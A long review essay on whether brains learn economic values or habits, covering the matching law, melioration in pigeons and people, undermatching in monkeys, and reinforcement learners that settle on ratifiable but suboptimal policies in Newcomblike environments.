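In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain usually puts options on a common scale of worth. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a person who needs to travel can choose the car, without calculating what either is worth. People who follow a simple rule of thumb can also consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale of values would produce.

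As an alternative, Hayden and Niv suggest policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in which the agent learns tendencies to act. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) illustrates their point with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that has learned to play each move a third of the time stores three equal numbers, and nobody could work out from them how much a move wins.

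Some evidence from animals favours this kind of learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward after a cue. A REINFORCE rule fitted the mice's behaviour better than a value-learning rule with the same number of free parameters.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient agents still need values in order to learn. Suppose going left brings one drop of water now and nothing afterwards, while going right brings nothing now and five drops on the next step. An agent that strengthened each action according to its immediate reward would learn to go left. REINFORCE instead adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action. With γ = 0.9, that gives 1 for left and 4.5 for right. Each sum is an estimate of an action value, which the agent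 uses for one update and then discards. This estimation is easy to miss in most laboratory tasks because they are bandits, in which a choice affects only its own reward.

Sripada draws a stronger conclusion from the same fact, that if food, safety and money all go into one sum, the agent has a common currency of value while it learns, even if it doesn't consult one when it chooses. That seems right for REINFORCE, but Sripada thereby concedes much of what Bennett and colleagues wanted, an agent that chooses without comparing learned values. Fox and Loewenstein note an exception for agents with an eligibility trace, like the one in Seung's rule. Such an agent can strengthen "right" when the five drops arrive without forming the sum of 4.5, although an observer could calculate a value from the quantities it stores.

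### Habits from repetition

The idea that repetition alone builds habits is old. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed both a law of effect, by which a reward makes an action more likely, and a law of exercise, by which merely performing an action makes it more likely. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig built a computational model of the law of exercise. In simulations, the model reproduced several known features of habits, including their tendency to persist after a reward has lost its value.

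Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, measured how much repetition matters in choice. Ten mice turned a wheel left or right for a liquid reward. One direction earned the reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after long blocks of trials. The mice got a reward on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for an ideal learner. After a swap, they needed about 11 trials to choose the newly better direction half the time, while the ideal learner needed about two.

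The researchers fitted a model in which the log odds of turning right are the sum of two running averages. One average depends only on which way the mouse turned, while the other also depends on whether each turn was rewarded. The first had more than three times the influence of the second. However, four other models fitted about as well, including a form of Q-learning with a tendency to repeat choices. So the experiment gives strong evidence that repetition affects choice, but little evidence that the mice lacked reward values.

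In simulations with the mice's weak response to reward, removing the tendency to repeat choices reduced the reward earned, so repetition was less wasteful than it looks. The mice would not have needed it if they had learned more strongly and more slowly from reward.

Lebedeva and colleagues also used light to silence parts of the brain. Silencing a front part of the motor cortex while the mouse was choosing reduced both repetition and the influence of reward. Silencing it after the reward had no detectable effect, but learning slowed when the medial prefrontal cortex was silenced at that point for several trials in a row. Learning from reward and learning by repetition therefore seem to depend at least partly on different areas.

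### Separating working memory from slow learning

Collins analysed six published data sets and a new one, covering 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In each block of the task, a person saw a set of pictures, such as a cat, a cow and an elephant, one at a time and learned which of three keys was correct for each. Each picture usually appeared 10 to 15 times. In six of the data sets, the feedback was always accurate.

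Collins separated two kinds of learning by varying the number of pictures from two to six. With two pictures, people can remember what happened last time, and they soon make almost no mistakes. With six, up to 11 trials can pass before a picture returns, so working memory fails more often and a slower process has to guide more choices.

Her main evidence comes from people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, and people who learn from failure should tend to avoid the one they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures, but with six pictures the tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that tested that many. In two data sets it reversed late in learning, and people favoured the wrong key they had tried more often. Random pressing would not explain the disappearance, because enough of it to hide the tendency would have made people learn much worse than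 they did.

Collins modelled each choice as a mixture of two policies:

probability of a key = w × (memory's policy) + (1 − w) × (slow policy).

The weight w falls when the number of pictures exceeds what memory can hold. If memory holds three items, for instance, its weight with six pictures is half its weight with three. Memory learns from a success at once, but what it has stored fades. For the slow policy, Collins compared value learning by the usual running average, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), with a habit rule,

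H ← H + α(1 − H).

Here r is 1 for a correct key and 0 for a wrong one, and the habit rule doesn't use it. Each key's learned value and habit strength both start at 1/3. With α = 0.1, pressing a wrong key twice lowers its learned value to 0.30 and then 0.27, but raises its habit strength to 0.40 and then 0.46.

A value learner that ignored failures did not fit the data either, because memory still guides some choices with six pictures and steers people away from old mistakes. The slow process can cancel that effect only by pulling people back towards those mistakes, as a habit does. The mixture of memory and habit fitted best in all six data sets with truthful feedback, and had no more free parameters than the earlier model of memory and value learning. Adding forgetting or a fixed preference for certain keys to the value learner did not make it fit.

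In the seventh data set, 34 people did a version of the task in which the correct key brought positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. Averaging over several outcomes helps in this version, which should favour value learning, but the model combining memory with habit again fitted best.

The habit in these models can still depend partly on outcomes. Collins allowed α to be smaller after a failure than after a success, so successes could build a habit faster. The finding that failure does not weaken the habit is still a serious problem for standard value learning.

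### How an outcome-blind habit comes to favour rewarded actions

A habit of this kind cannot find rewards by itself, because it strengthens whatever the agent happens to do. Another process has to bias the agent's choices toward rewarding options, which the habit then strengthens.

In a simplified case, an agent chooses between two options, A and B, and A yields a reward more often. The agent makes half of its choices using working memory, which, unlike habit, records outcomes, and it picks A in 80% of these. It makes the other half by habit, picking each option at the same rate as it did across all its choices in the previous round of trials.

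| Round | Memory picks A | Habit picks A | Agent picks A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 72.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In the first round, habit does not favour any option, but memory makes A the more common choice. Habit repeats that imbalance in the second round, which makes A more common still, and this continues until habit produces A about as often as memory does. The habit process never receives the reward, but the choices it repeats already reflect what memory learned from reward. The same thing would happen more slowly if memory made only a tenth of the choices, but if it made none, nothing would shift habit towards A.

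Collins simulated a less tidy version with the learning rules above. The agents made 50 choices between two options, and their memory held only the latest outcome from each. The habit rule alone performed at chance, however often the better option was rewarded. When memory had half the weight, the habit rule learned a policy much like a value learner's, choosing the better option more often as its advantage grew.

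Researchers could mistake a habit trained by memory for a value estimate because, with only two options, avoiding a mistake and repeating a success are the same act. Collins could tell the two processes apart because her task allowed two different mistakes.

### Predicting people's next choices

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, took a standard model and gradually replaced its parts with neural networks to find out which of its assumptions made its predictions worse. Their data came from 862 people who made 617,871 choices among four options. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points, and its payoff drifted over the 150 trials of a block. The researchers fitted the models to most of the participants and tested them on others.

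| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Best standard model: one running reward estimate per option, plus a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with neural networks in place of the formulas | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the estimates for the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| General recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

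Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The second row is the strongest evidence against the standard model. The network could have learned any rule for combining the latest reward with the old estimate, and it learned one close to the usual formula. The model was therefore held back by using a single number per option as both the memory of past rewards and the basis for choice, rather than by the formula.

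Such a number doesn't record whether rewards rose or fell, but people respond to the difference. Suppose an option gives either 40 points and then 60, or 80 and then 60. A running average that starts at 50 and moves halfway to each reward ends at 52.5 in the first case and 62.5 in the second, so a value learner should be more likely to stay after the fall. Eckstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay after a rise. The model with separate memories reproduced this preference, while the first two models in the table showed the reverse.

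This is evidence against learning by running averages, but not against reward values in general, because the successful model still computed a number for each option from its rewards before choosing. It computed that number from a memory that tracked rewards over both short and long periods, without using the option's previous number. Collins's slow process, by contrast, does not estimate reward at all. The two studies reject much the same standard model for different reasons, and neither tests the other's replacement for it.

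### The case for learned values

The best-known evidence for value learning comes from dopamine. In the value-learning rule, an estimate Q changes in proportion to the reward prediction error, r − Q. If an agent expects 0.9, the error is 0.1 when it gets a reward of 1 and −0.9 when it gets nothing. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) credits Schultz and colleagues with showing in 1997 that the firing of dopamine neurons reflected this difference between expected and actual value when animals got juice for pressing a lever in response to a light.

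A habit that ignores outcomes does not need such a signal, so these recordings are good evidence that the brain does more than repeat past actions. They are weaker evidence for stored action values, because an actor-critic and some covariance rules also subtract expected reward while adjusting a policy directly. But in the 2023 study of nine mice, a model in which dopamine sets the speed of policy learning fitted several effects of manipulating dopamine better than a model in which dopamine acts as an error signal.

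Sripada adds evidence from brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of goods as different as food, money and attractive faces, and it predicts how people will trade one for another. Hayden and Niv answer that attention, vigour and preference also rise with value, so this activity may represent one of these instead.

PsyPost's *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought* reports that people learned more from each correct response on methylphenidate, a stimulant that acts on dopamine, than on a placebo. In a model that combined working memory with value learning, the drug raised the value learner's learning rate. But Collins's habit rule also has a learning rate, so one would have to fit her model to the same data before treating the result as evidence for either view.

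Collins's own results do not rule out value learning. A model with memory, habit and value learning reproduced people's mistakes, although adding value learning did not improve the fit. In other experiments, people took a test without feedback long after learning, when working memory could no longer help, and their choices were consistent with slowly learned values. People in her tasks also saw each picture only about a dozen times, so her results provide little evidence about whether long experience builds up reward values.

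Defenders can also point out that many different models count as reinforcement learning. An agent can keep recent outcomes in its state, learn at several speeds or adjust a policy without storing values. Collins accepts that a version she did not test might explain the mistakes. This variety protects the general framework but makes it harder to refute. The evidence is strongest against the model that researchers fit most often, which keeps one running average of reward per option.

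### When the reward loses its value

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for food. He then made them averse to the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, he let them press the lever again without giving them food, so that the test measured what they already knew rather than what they could learn from the new, unpleasant result of pressing.

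Animals with moderate training pressed less. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), later experiments confirmed that this sensitivity disappears after much longer training. The rival accounts make these predictions:

| What guides the pressing | Test without food | If pressing brings the unpleasant food again |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction of the outcome and its present worth | Falls at once | Stays low |
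| A stored action value | Continues at first | Falls as the stored value is corrected |
| A directly learned policy | Continues at first | Falls as bad outcomes make pressing less likely |
| An outcome-blind habit alone | Continues | Continues |
| Working memory with habit | Falls to the extent that memory guides the choice | Falls as memory favours other actions and habit copies them |

An animal that keeps pressing in the standard test is therefore not acting on the food's current value, but it could be using a stored value, a learned policy or a blind habit. The last column is more informative. Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019) that if habits rest on values, relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change them. But an animal that stops pressing once the bad food returns may have stopped because it now predicts the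 outcome, even though its habit is as strong as before.

The test has been hard to use in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five experiments that failed to produce habits through long training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with a related test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of the opposite error, in which people who are still pursuing the reward appear to be acting out of habit because the procedure didn't make it unattractive enough.

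These failures can be reconciled with Collins's finding of a habit-like process in people after a few minutes, because a person in a simple test can usually remember that the reward is now worthless, and memory would then override the habit. Her account predicts that people should persist more with the devalued action when they have six pictures to keep track of than when they have two. Value learning predicts the same if people get no feedback. Once feedback returns, a slow value learner should stop choosing the devalued action even if memory is overloaded, whereas a habit should change only as fast as memory leads people to do something else.

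## What animals and people do when matching costs them reward

An experimenter can measure how much reward an animal's choices earn, whether those choices come from stored values, a directly learned policy or habit. We learn little from this when both options use interval schedules, because no strategy that ignores past choices earns more than matching. A better test is a schedule on which the animal has to give up reward to match.

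### One interval option and one ratio option

Suppose an agent chooses between two options on each trial. The interval option, if empty, receives a reward with probability 0.1 per trial and holds it until the agent chooses that option. The ratio option delivers a reward with probability 0.2 each time the agent chooses it. If the agent chooses the interval option with the same probability p on every trial, the earlier formula for interval schedules gives that option's average reward per choice as 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p).

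Matching requires the interval option's reward per choice to equal 0.2, which happens when p is 0.444. Maximising requires the two options' marginal incomes to be equal. The ratio option's marginal income is 0.2, and the interval option's is the square of its reward per choice. The agent should therefore increase p only until the interval option's reward per choice falls to the square root of 0.2, about 0.45, which happens when p is 0.137.

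| Share of choices to the interval option | Reward per choice, interval option | Total rewards per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | not chosen | 0.200 |
| 14% (maximising) | 0.45 | 0.234 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.227 |
| 44% (matching) | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.174 |

A matcher earns the same reward as it would from the ratio option alone, because both options give it the same average reward per choice. The best random strategy earns 17% more than matching. An agent that counts trials can do slightly better still, earning 0.246 per trial, by choosing the interval option on every eighth trial.

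The loss can be much larger. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, considers an interval option that fills with probability 0.02 on each trial and a ratio option that gives a reward with probability 0.03 each time it is chosen. Matching earns 3.00 rewards per 100 trials, while the best cycle, twelve ratio choices followed by one interval choice, earns 4.55.

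Prelec also considers momentary maximising, always picking the option more likely to be rewarded on the current trial. In his example, an agent that does this alternates strictly between the options and gets 3.48 rewards per 100 trials. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, it visits the interval option every third trial and gets 0.224 rewards per trial. So an agent can get more reward than it would by matching without considering future rewards, provided it remembers how long ago it last checked the interval option.

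### Pigeons that gave up food

In *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, Herrnstein and Heyman (1979) gave four pigeons a choice between a variable-interval key and a variable-ratio key. A maximiser would have strongly favoured the ratio key, and the pigeons lost about 60 rewards an hour by matching instead. They spent somewhat more time on the interval key than exact matching predicts, but made somewhat more of their pecks on the ratio key because they pecked faster there.

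In the same year, Heyman and Luce argued in *Operant matching is not a logical consequence of maximizing reinforcement rate* that a maximiser would not necessarily end up matching.

Herrnstein describes a later experiment he ran with Heyman, in which birds moved away from a good solution. Each of two alternatives had a clock that made food available at irregular intervals. The first clock ran all the time, so a bird could collect the food with occasional visits. The second ran only while the bird was at that alternative. To get the most food, a bird had to spend nearly all its time at the second alternative.

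When one condition began, two pigeons were already close to this, spending about 20 to 25% of their time at the alternative whose clock never stopped. Matching required them to spend almost all their time there. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they drifted towards matching, which reduced the food they earned by more than a third. Over the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less than they would have by dividing their choices at random.

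This result is especially hard to reconcile with the maximising view because the birds began near the best division of their time and then moved away from it. One might excuse a bird that had never found that division.

Vaughan's 1981 experiment tested melioration against maximising in pigeons. Each key's rate of food depended on how the pigeon had recently divided its time between the keys. When Vaughan changed the rates so that spending more time on the key with the better current return would reduce the total food, the birds shifted to that key and got less food.

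In *Optimization theory fails to predict performance of pigeons in a two-response situation* (1981), James Mazur used a single timer to schedule outcomes for two keys. Whenever an outcome was ready, the timer stopped until the pigeon collected it, so a pigeon that neglected either key delayed its own food. The pigeons still shifted towards the key where outcomes more often included food, as the matching law predicts.

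Herrnstein and colleagues count about half a dozen experiments on rats and pigeons with interval-ratio schedules. In a typical one, the animals lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. Something similar may happen in the wild. Herrnstein cites Houston's work on the pied wagtail, a small bird whose food near Oxford becomes available on much the same kind of schedule. The wagtails spent too much time at the source they needed to visit only occasionally.

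One criticism is that such schedules could themselves produce matching. *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* reports a computer simulation of choices with various fixed preferences, in which matching appeared whatever the preference was. That result cannot hold for the trial-by-trial version above, in which 14% of choices bring 26% of the rewards and 60% bring 54%. But the criticism has some force, because a ratio key's rewards are proportional to the pecks it receives, so reward shares tend to follow choice shares. The amount of food lost is therefore better evidence than the closeness of the match.

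### Could the birds have been maximising something else?

Defenders of maximising replied that pigeons may value things other than food. Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio‐Interval Schedules*, argued that the usual experiments ignore one of these, leisure. Pecking faster on a ratio key earns more food, whereas a bird at an interval key can rest between pecks and lose little food. The faster pecking on the ratio key in Herrnstein and Heyman's experiment fits this idea.

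In the worked example, one more interval choice at the matching point adds 0.04 rewards to the total, and one more ratio choice adds 0.20. Matching is the best policy only if the rest that comes with an interval choice is worth the difference of 0.16 rewards, or four-fifths of the food the bird would expect from a ratio choice.

The value of rest would also have to change with the schedule, so a fixed value can explain matching on one pair of schedules but not on a series of them. If the ratio option gave reward with probability 0.3, a subject that matched would make 26% of its choices on the interval option, while a maximiser that valued rest at 0.16 would make 19%.

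Green and colleagues tried to remove leisure from the comparison by making rewards on both keys depend on the number of pecks. Pecks on the first key advanced the counters for both keys, while pecks on the second advanced only its own. Like an interval key, the second key could therefore come closer to giving a reward while the bird pecked the first, but not while the bird rested. Herrnstein and colleagues report that the pigeons chose the second key too often to maximise reward, though less often than melioration predicts.

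This suggests that leisure may explain part of the loss in the standard experiments, although the two sides disagree about why this procedure gave an unusual result. Leisure does little to explain the drift in Heyman and Herrnstein's pigeons, because both schedules' clocks advanced with time and faster pecking did not speed up either one. Prelec (1983) argued more generally that maximisation's difficulties remain even if the theory lets an animal maximise any utility function, including one that values rest.

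A penalty for switching does even less to explain matching, because it moves the best policy further from matching. Choosing at random in the matching proportion requires many more switches than occasionally checking the interval option. In the worked example, if each switch subtracts a twentieth of a reward, the best random strategy puts 10% of choices on the interval option instead of 14%.

The birds also had enough to gain from changing their behaviour, unlike those in Herrnstein's original experiment, where an even split earned less than 1% below the maximum. In the worked example, a bird could put 25% of its choices on the interval option and lose only 3%, but matching loses about 15%, and the real birds often lost more. The drift in Heyman and Herrnstein's experiment was slow, so their two pigeons may never have experienced a sudden drop in food. This could explain why they did not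 notice the loss, but not why they moved in that direction.

*Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) proposes that pigeons maximise reward after discounting delayed food. Impatience can make a bird visit the interval option more often than is best in the long run. But in the worked example, even a completely impatient bird that kept count of trials would go there only a third of the time, not 44%. Impatience produces matching only if we also assume that the bird ignores the time since its last visit, which makes it a meliorator.

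The 1988 paper concludes that matching and maximising are compatible points of view rather than competing theories. They may be compatible if a theorist can add discounting, leisure and memory limits as needed. But these experiments are hard to reconcile with the simpler claim that pigeons earn as much food per session as they can.

### People and the money machine

People can read instructions and reflect on what they are doing, which might help them avoid the pigeons' mistake. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents per press. The wait after each press was always two seconds shorter for key 1 than for key 2, but both waits grew longer as key 1's share of the last ten choices rose. Someone who always chose key 2 would wait 4 seconds each time, and someone who always chose key 1 would wait 6.

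Each choice of key 1 therefore saved two seconds immediately but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten waits, for a net loss of two seconds. None of the 17 participants maximised. All but one chose key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% chose it at least nine times in ten, although choosing it every time earned only two-thirds of the maximum.

Five further experiments tested which features of a task make people take account of the delayed effects of their choices. Students and others at Harvard and the University of Chicago pressed an arrow key to make a coin fall from the left or right hopper of a "money machine" on a computer screen. A session paid roughly $10, and consistent maximisers typically earned about 50% more than consistent meliorators.

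People came much closer to maximising when their choices affected the value of coins than when they affected the delay before each coin. In one comparison, 20 people had a hopper whose coins were always worth 0.3 cents more than the other's, but using it lowered the value of coins from both. They chose it only about 30% of the time, which is fairly close to maximising. For another 24 people, every coin was worth one cent, and one hopper delivered coins two seconds sooner than the other, but using it slowed both. They chose it almost 80% of the time. Coin values appeared as numbers on the screen, whereas people had to judge the delays for themselves.

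People also did worse when the delays depended on more of their past choices. They chose the options about equally often when the delays depended on the last three choices, but mostly meliorated when the delays depended on the last ten. With ten, each choice affects more of the later delays but changes each one by less, so its effect is harder to notice.

Impatience seems to explain little, if any, of people's preference for the faster coin. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this by having the same people play a version in which each falling coin was a cent lost. People now needed to slow the machine down, which they could do by repeatedly choosing the faster coin, since this lengthened all the later delays. An impatient person would have chosen the faster coin and done well. With a memory of ten choices, however, people chose the slower coin about three-quarters of the time and so lost money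 faster. For losses as well as gains, they tended to choose whichever option looked better at the moment. They did slightly better with losses than with gains, which suggests that impatience played a small part, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

In the last experiment, 12 people who got no hint about the delayed effect chose the tempting option 86% of the time by the end. Another 12 read that repeated choices might change the speed of either dispenser, and they chose it 73% of the time. The final 12 were told exactly which option sped both dispensers up and which slowed them down. They still chose the tempting option 40% of the time, and only three came close to maximising.

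Some people who ignored the hint said they had not fully believed it, or that their results seemed to contradict it. The group with the vaguer hint got worse with practice, going from 58% to 73%. Experience can thus teach people to meliorate, because the two-second difference is obvious on every trial, while the resulting loss of reward is not.

In four experiments, Tunney and Shanks also found that behaviour depended on the kind of payoff. People maximised when the options differed in the size of their payoffs but meliorated when they differed in the probability of a payoff. A change in probability takes many trials to detect, whereas a single payoff is enough to show its size. Practice without rewards overcame the tendency to meliorate, so the people who meliorated were capable of doing better.

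Telling people how well they are doing may improve their choices less than one would hope. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray gave people frequent feedback on the gains they could expect and the best gains possible, but the poor choices persisted. Such feedback shows people that something is wrong but not which choices caused it.

### When people can see the state

The delayed effect in these tasks depends on how many times people recently chose each option, a count they usually cannot see. In reinforcement learning terms, they lack part of the state. Sakai and Fukai showed that a learner that matches without the right state can maximise once it has that state, so showing people the count ought to help them too.

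In *Short-term gains, long-term pains* (2009), Gureckis and Love had people choose repeatedly between an option with a better immediate payoff and one that improved later payoffs. Visual cues that corresponded to the hidden state of the task helped people resist the immediate payoff and find the better long-run strategy. Their choices could improve without any change in the rewards, as one would expect if a poor description of the situation was part of the problem.

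An earlier attempt had much less effect. In one of the money-machine experiments, half of the 64 participants saw an arrow whose position showed their recent share of right-hand choices. When payoffs depended on the last six choices, participants scored 0.85 with the arrow and 0.77 without it, on a scale where 1 means perfect maximising. When payoffs depended on the last 20 choices, both groups scored 0.67. Overall, the arrow had no statistically significant effect. Herrnstein and colleagues had not told participants what controlled the arrow, so they may not have realised that it was worth using.

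Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) argue in *Melioration as rational choice* that we should judge people's choices by what they could know about the environment. Participants in the 1986 experiment had no reason to suspect that their last ten choices mattered, rather than their last two or the time of day. To learn this, they would have had to make a run of choices that seemed worse on every trial. Melioration can be a sensible response to such uncertainty, even though people who meliorate earn less than a fully informed person would.

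This defence is good for people who were given no hint, but weaker for those who were told what each dispenser did, unless they had good reason to distrust the instructions. It also changes the claim to one about doing as well as possible given what a person knows. Someone who does that may be rational, but an observer still cannot predict their choices by working out which policy earns the most.

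### Guessing games with feedback and practice

Maximising and melioration both predict that people in the guessing game described earlier will settle on the likelier outcome, but some people probability match instead.

In *A re-examination of probability matching and rational choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) ran three experiments to test whether people would still match probabilities when given large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and extensive training. Large proportions of people came to choose the better option consistently, and all three factors contributed. Probability matching in a short, poorly paid game is therefore weak evidence of how people choose when they have a reason and an opportunity to learn.

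People also differ in how close they come to maximising. Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, had 77 people choose between pairs of shapes, with 50 trials for each pair. The better shape gave the better outcome 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, and the stakes were a gain of one point, a gain of three or a loss of one. By the end, some people nearly always chose the better shape, while others stayed close to probability matching. Each person's tendency was consistent across the nine combinations of probability and stake.

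Their model explains the difference by how people respond to failure. Let p be the probability of choosing the better shape, and μ the probability that this shape pays. The other shape pays with probability 1 − μ. After each success, the model moves the choice probability a fraction α of the way towards the shape that paid. A probability matcher also treats a failure as if the other shape had paid. The average change in p is then

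α(μ − p),

which is zero when p equals μ. A person who learns only from successes has the average change

αp(1 − p)(2μ − 1),

which stays positive until p reaches 1. Someone who gives failures half the weight falls in between, and with a shape that pays 75% of the time would settle on it for about 82% of choices.

Szlak and colleagues scanned the brains of 60 of these people. In those closer to probability matching, midbrain activity was more closely related to outcomes that were worse than expected, as the model predicts. This supports the idea that a simple difference in learning can produce probability matching, without any search for patterns. The difference may not be permanent, though. People's choices had levelled off by the end of each 50-trial block, but the results of Shanks and his colleagues suggest that people can improve with much longer practice.

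A probability matcher may also know the odds. Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, prove that a neural network trained only on whether events occur will learn their probabilities if it minimises its squared error. A learner that has learned in this way that green has a probability of 0.7 could guess green every time or, like the softmax agent described earlier, only 70% of the time.

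### When undermatching pays

Most of these experiments kept the payoff rules fixed for a long time. When those rules keep changing, an animal that undermatches might earn more than one that matches closely. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues found evidence of this in monkeys (*Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy involving learning*, 2019).

On each trial, two monkeys looked at one of two coloured targets to get a drop of water. Interval schedules made about 0.35 rewards available per trial across both targets. The ratio of the targets' reward rates was 8:1, 6:1, 3:1 or 1:1, and it changed about every 100 trials without warning. The monkeys almost always undermatched. A line fitted to their choice shares against their reward shares had a slope of 0.6 to 0.9, while strict matching requires a slope of 1. Surprisingly, the monkeys collected a larger fraction of the available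 rewards in periods when they undermatched more.

Iigaya and colleagues propose that the monkeys kept track of reward at more than one speed. A fast record, covering about the last five trials, adapts quickly when the schedule changes but fluctuates a lot because it rests on very few rewards. A slow record, covering thousands of trials, barely fluctuates, but it favours neither colour because each was the better one equally often over the long run.

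Suppose one colour currently gives 75% of the rewards, and the monkey gives the slow record a weight of 30%. Its average choice share is then about 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5%. The monkey undermatches by 7.5 percentage points, but the variance caused by the fast record falls by about half, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. The mixture is more accurate than the fast record alone if the fast record's typical error is more than about 10 percentage points. Its typical error is almost certainly that large, because five or ten trials in this task bring only two to four rewards.

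The two-speed account also predicts that monkeys that rely more on the slow record will undermatch more and make choices that fluctuate less, and the data showed both. Undermatching varied from day to day, and the weight of the slow record was related to the time between experiments. The account also implies that an animal kept on one schedule for many weeks should undermatch less, because its slow record will come to agree with the fast one.

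However, this evidence is correlational, because nobody made the monkeys undermatch more and checked whether they then got more reward. A monkey that was more settled on some days might have done better for other reasons. Trepka and colleagues state that undermatching often reduces total reward. In their task, rewards did not remain available until collected, so any choice of the worse option lost reward on average. Even there, a slowly updated record of past rewards could reduce mistakes after the better and worse options swapped without warning, but a monkey still undermatching late in a long block would be losing reward.

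Matching may also be useful because it is quick. In simulated interval schedules with two to ten options, *Matching provides efficient decisions* found that matching collected 86.7% of the possible reward after evaluating each option once. A maximising procedure needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well, and choosing only the option that looked best collected 54.1%. Speed is valuable when payoffs keep changing. However, interval schedules favour matching, and the result might not hold on a schedule with a ratio option.

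None of this explains the interval-ratio experiments. The pigeons in them had weeks to adjust to a stable schedule, yet they still chose the interval option too often. In the worked example, mixing in a slow record that favoured neither option would move a matcher from 44% towards 50% and reduce its reward further.

### Melioration or partial maximising

The pigeon experiments are strong evidence that pigeons do not maximise food over a session, and the results are mostly close to what melioration predicts. They do not show that a pigeon compares two reward rates, since a bird whose synapses follow a covariance rule would divide its choices in the same way.

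Similar people nearly maximised reward when the machine displayed coin values but meliorated when it varied delays, so a theory that assigns people one fixed rule will fail in one of the two tasks. Shorter memories in the machine, explicit instructions and cues to the hidden state all moved people towards maximising. The information available to learners is therefore the best guide so far to whether they will maximise.

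## When artificial agents do not maximise

People lost money on the money machine because they overlooked how their own choices changed the payoffs. An artificial agent can lose reward in much the same way, even with unlimited practice, if its environment responds to its policy. Other agents divide their choices because their designers gave them an objective that rewards variety, and they may be doing exactly what that objective requires.

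### Environments that respond to the policy

Suppose a company tests a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same every day, and the car probably performs better on careful days. The company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, so journeys take longer than the test predicted and some of the safety benefit disappears.

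*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce environments in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. The term "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one.

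In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not what it will do on a particular trial. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. The closed box is worth 10 when full, and the open box is always worth 5. Taking one box therefore pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5. Taking both pays 5 more whatever the policy is, but the policy as a whole earns

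p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

This is highest when p = 1. An agent that always takes one box gets 10 every time, and an agent that always takes both gets 5.

A learner that estimates the value of each action learns that taking both boxes gives more reward, so it does that more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often. Both estimates fall, but the estimate for taking both boxes stays 5 higher, so the learner ends up always taking both (p = 0) and gets half the reward it could have had. Raising p has a direct effect of −5 on average reward and an indirect effect of +10 through the predictor. The learner does not account for the indirect effect, which the truncated gradient that produces matching also leaves out.

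In Sakai and Fukai's task, an agent could solve this problem by remembering its last choice, but memory doesn't help here because the predictor responds to the probability p, not to the choices themselves. An eligibility trace doesn't help either, since a chance run of one-box choices doesn't affect whether the next box is full. A long trace would help if the predictor had to estimate p from the agent's recent choices.

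The result also depends on how the prediction is made. If the predictor guessed each individual choice with a fixed accuracy of 90%, the average reward would be 9 for taking one box and 6 for taking both. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and an ordinary learner would take one box.

### Ratifiable policies and the matching law

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if the actions it chooses are the best ones available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one box isn't, because an agent with that policy could do better by taking both just once, for a reward of 15.

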